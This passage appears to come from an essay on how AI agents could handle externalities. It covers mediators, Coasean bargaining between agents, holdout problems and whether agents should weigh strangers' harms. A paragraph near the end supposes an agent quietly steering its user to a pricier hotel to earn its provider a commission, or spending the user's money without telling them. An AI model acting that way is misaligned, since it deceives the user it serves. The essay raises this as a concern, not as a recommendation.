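Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose mediating the earlier decision of how companies and users design their agents. They support this with invented payoffs rather than tests. In one example, two parties choose models to negotiate a contract, and one can add a tool that looks up market prices and gives it more bargaining power. Without mediation, both choose cheap models and the second party adds the tool, for a combined benefit of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, the combined benefit rises to 8.47. But a ban that helps overall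 can still leave someone slightly worse off, as the party that would have used the tool drops from 3.90 to 3.85.

Sometimes a mediator can change behaviour by promising a payment that it never has to make. For example, two agents need to use the same communication format, but one prefers ordinary language and the other a structured form. The mediator promises the first agent a bonus if it chooses ordinary language and the second doesn't. Ordinary language is then the first agent's best choice, whatever the second chooses. The second agent can predict this and chooses ordinary language too, so the mediator never pays the bonus.

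A mediator can also draw lots and privately tell each agent what to do. Madmon and Tennenholtz use this to share out the two formats fairly, and neither side gains by ignoring its recommendation if the other follows theirs. It would also work on Ezaki and colleagues' two identical roads. With 25 drivers on each, both trips take 60 minutes, and a driver who switched would take 61.6. On Pigou's roads, the mediator also needs a toll or a binding rule, because a driver sent to the wide road gains by ignoring the advice.

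Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that payments need an authority to enforce them, and that open-source agents often have none. They also accept that a badly designed intervention could discourage innovation or do more harm than good, so they want research on when mediation is needed.

### Bargaining between agents

Ronald Coase argued that people can settle disputes over externalities privately if bargaining takes little enough time and money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. The agent whose user values the booking more gets it and pays the other in a virtual currency, which the other agent can spend on something its own user wants more.

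Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the idea to pollution. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma tells delivery trucks' agents what the family would charge them to use its street. Each truck pays this "clean air fee" or takes another route, and a woman in labour travels free. A ban on trucks would treat all these trips alike. Krier argues that central planners can't know how much each trip or each resident's clean air is worth, whereas agents could find out and arrange millions of small payments.

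Agents would also make it easier for people with small losses to organise. Krier imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. If each resident stood to lose $5, none would hire a lawyer alone, but the coalition could demand $50,000.

Someone must first decide who has the right to what. If residents have a right to clean air, the factory pays them to let it pollute, and if the factory has a right to pollute, they pay it to stop. Krier thinks existing law should provide the starting point and democratic politics should make any changes. He also points out that a poor farmer who needs cash immediately might sell a right cheaply, so the result partly reflects wealth. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents also negotiate better deals for their users.

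In large groups, people can also hold out for more money. Krier proposes that residents privately state the least they would accept, and that software combine the figures into one offer. If the factory agrees, every resident receives the same price. He argues that exaggerating would be pointless because it could ruin the deal without raising the resident's own payment.

This solution can fail when the harm is much worse for some residents than for others. Suppose 9,999 residents would accept $5 each, but the family of the child with asthma needs $5,000. If everyone must agree and receive the same amount, the factory has to pay $50 million for harm worth about $55,000. If a majority can decide, the family has to breathe the extra pollution for $5. Paying each household what it asks for would avoid both results, but it would reward exaggeration. A resident who asks for an extra $100 hardly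 changes the total, so she has little reason to fear ruining the deal, and every other resident can reason the same way. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of unanimous agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even when a deal would benefit everyone.

This problem comes from people's incentives to misstate their losses, so easier communication doesn't solve it. A government can avoid it by charging the factory for the estimated harm without asking every resident to agree. The estimate may be wrong, but nobody can block the decision by demanding more.

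People who have not been born can't bargain, because they have no agents and can't tell anyone what they would accept in exchange for a warmer climate. A government could appoint a trustee to represent them, but the trustee would have to guess what they value and would need legal power to refuse a deal. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that governments could borrow to cut emissions now and leave later taxpayers to repay the loan. Those taxpayers might be better off than if nobody had cut emissions, but they would be paying to avoid a harm that other people caused.

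Krier still gives the state an important role. Courts must enforce the clean air fee if a truck company refuses to pay, and governments must forbid actions too dangerous to price, such as releasing a pathogen.

### Should the agent count strangers' losses itself?

Kolt argues that agents should not aim to be loyal only to their users. An agent running an online shop, for example, might order goods that do terrible environmental damage because nobody told it not to. He points out that the law already deals with people who must serve several interests, such as trustees, who must treat all beneficiaries impartially. But he leaves open whose interests an agent should serve and how it should weigh them.

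This view is strongest where nobody else will take the harm into account. Laws and taxes take years to introduce, and hosts have little reason to charge for damage that happens elsewhere. An agent may also be the only party that has information about both how little its user cares about a particular flight time and how much more CO2 that flight emits.

Krier prefers agents to be tireless advocates for their users, within the law and providers' terms. He expects users to leave providers whose agents serve them badly. Several critics of large technology companies also want agents to be loyal to users, but for a different reason. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that platform-controlled agents would increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. It calls for user-controlled agents, supported by open technical standards and public access to computing power.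 The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that agents should work for users, or that users should at least understand when an agent is working for a company.

These critics are concerned about companies' interests rather than strangers' losses, but letting agents consider strangers' losses could make it harder to notice when they favor companies. If an agent passes over the cheapest hotel, its user can't easily tell whether it was avoiding emissions or earning its provider a commission. A published price or law is easier to check and applies to competing agents too.

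An agent that adds its own charge for harm can also count harm that is already taxed. If a tax adds $18 to the dirtier flight for its extra emissions, and the agent adds another $18 for the same emissions, it may spend up to $36 of its user's money to prevent $18 of damage. Where a tax covers the full harm, the agent should therefore use the price without adding a charge for that harm.

But many harms have no such price, so an agent loyal to its user ignores them. For these harms, a provider can set modest defaults that the user can see and change, like the one-table default. The agent could also show her the cleaner flight and its extra cost. Many users will still choose the cheaper flight, so some harm would remain, but the agent wouldn't spend their money without telling them.
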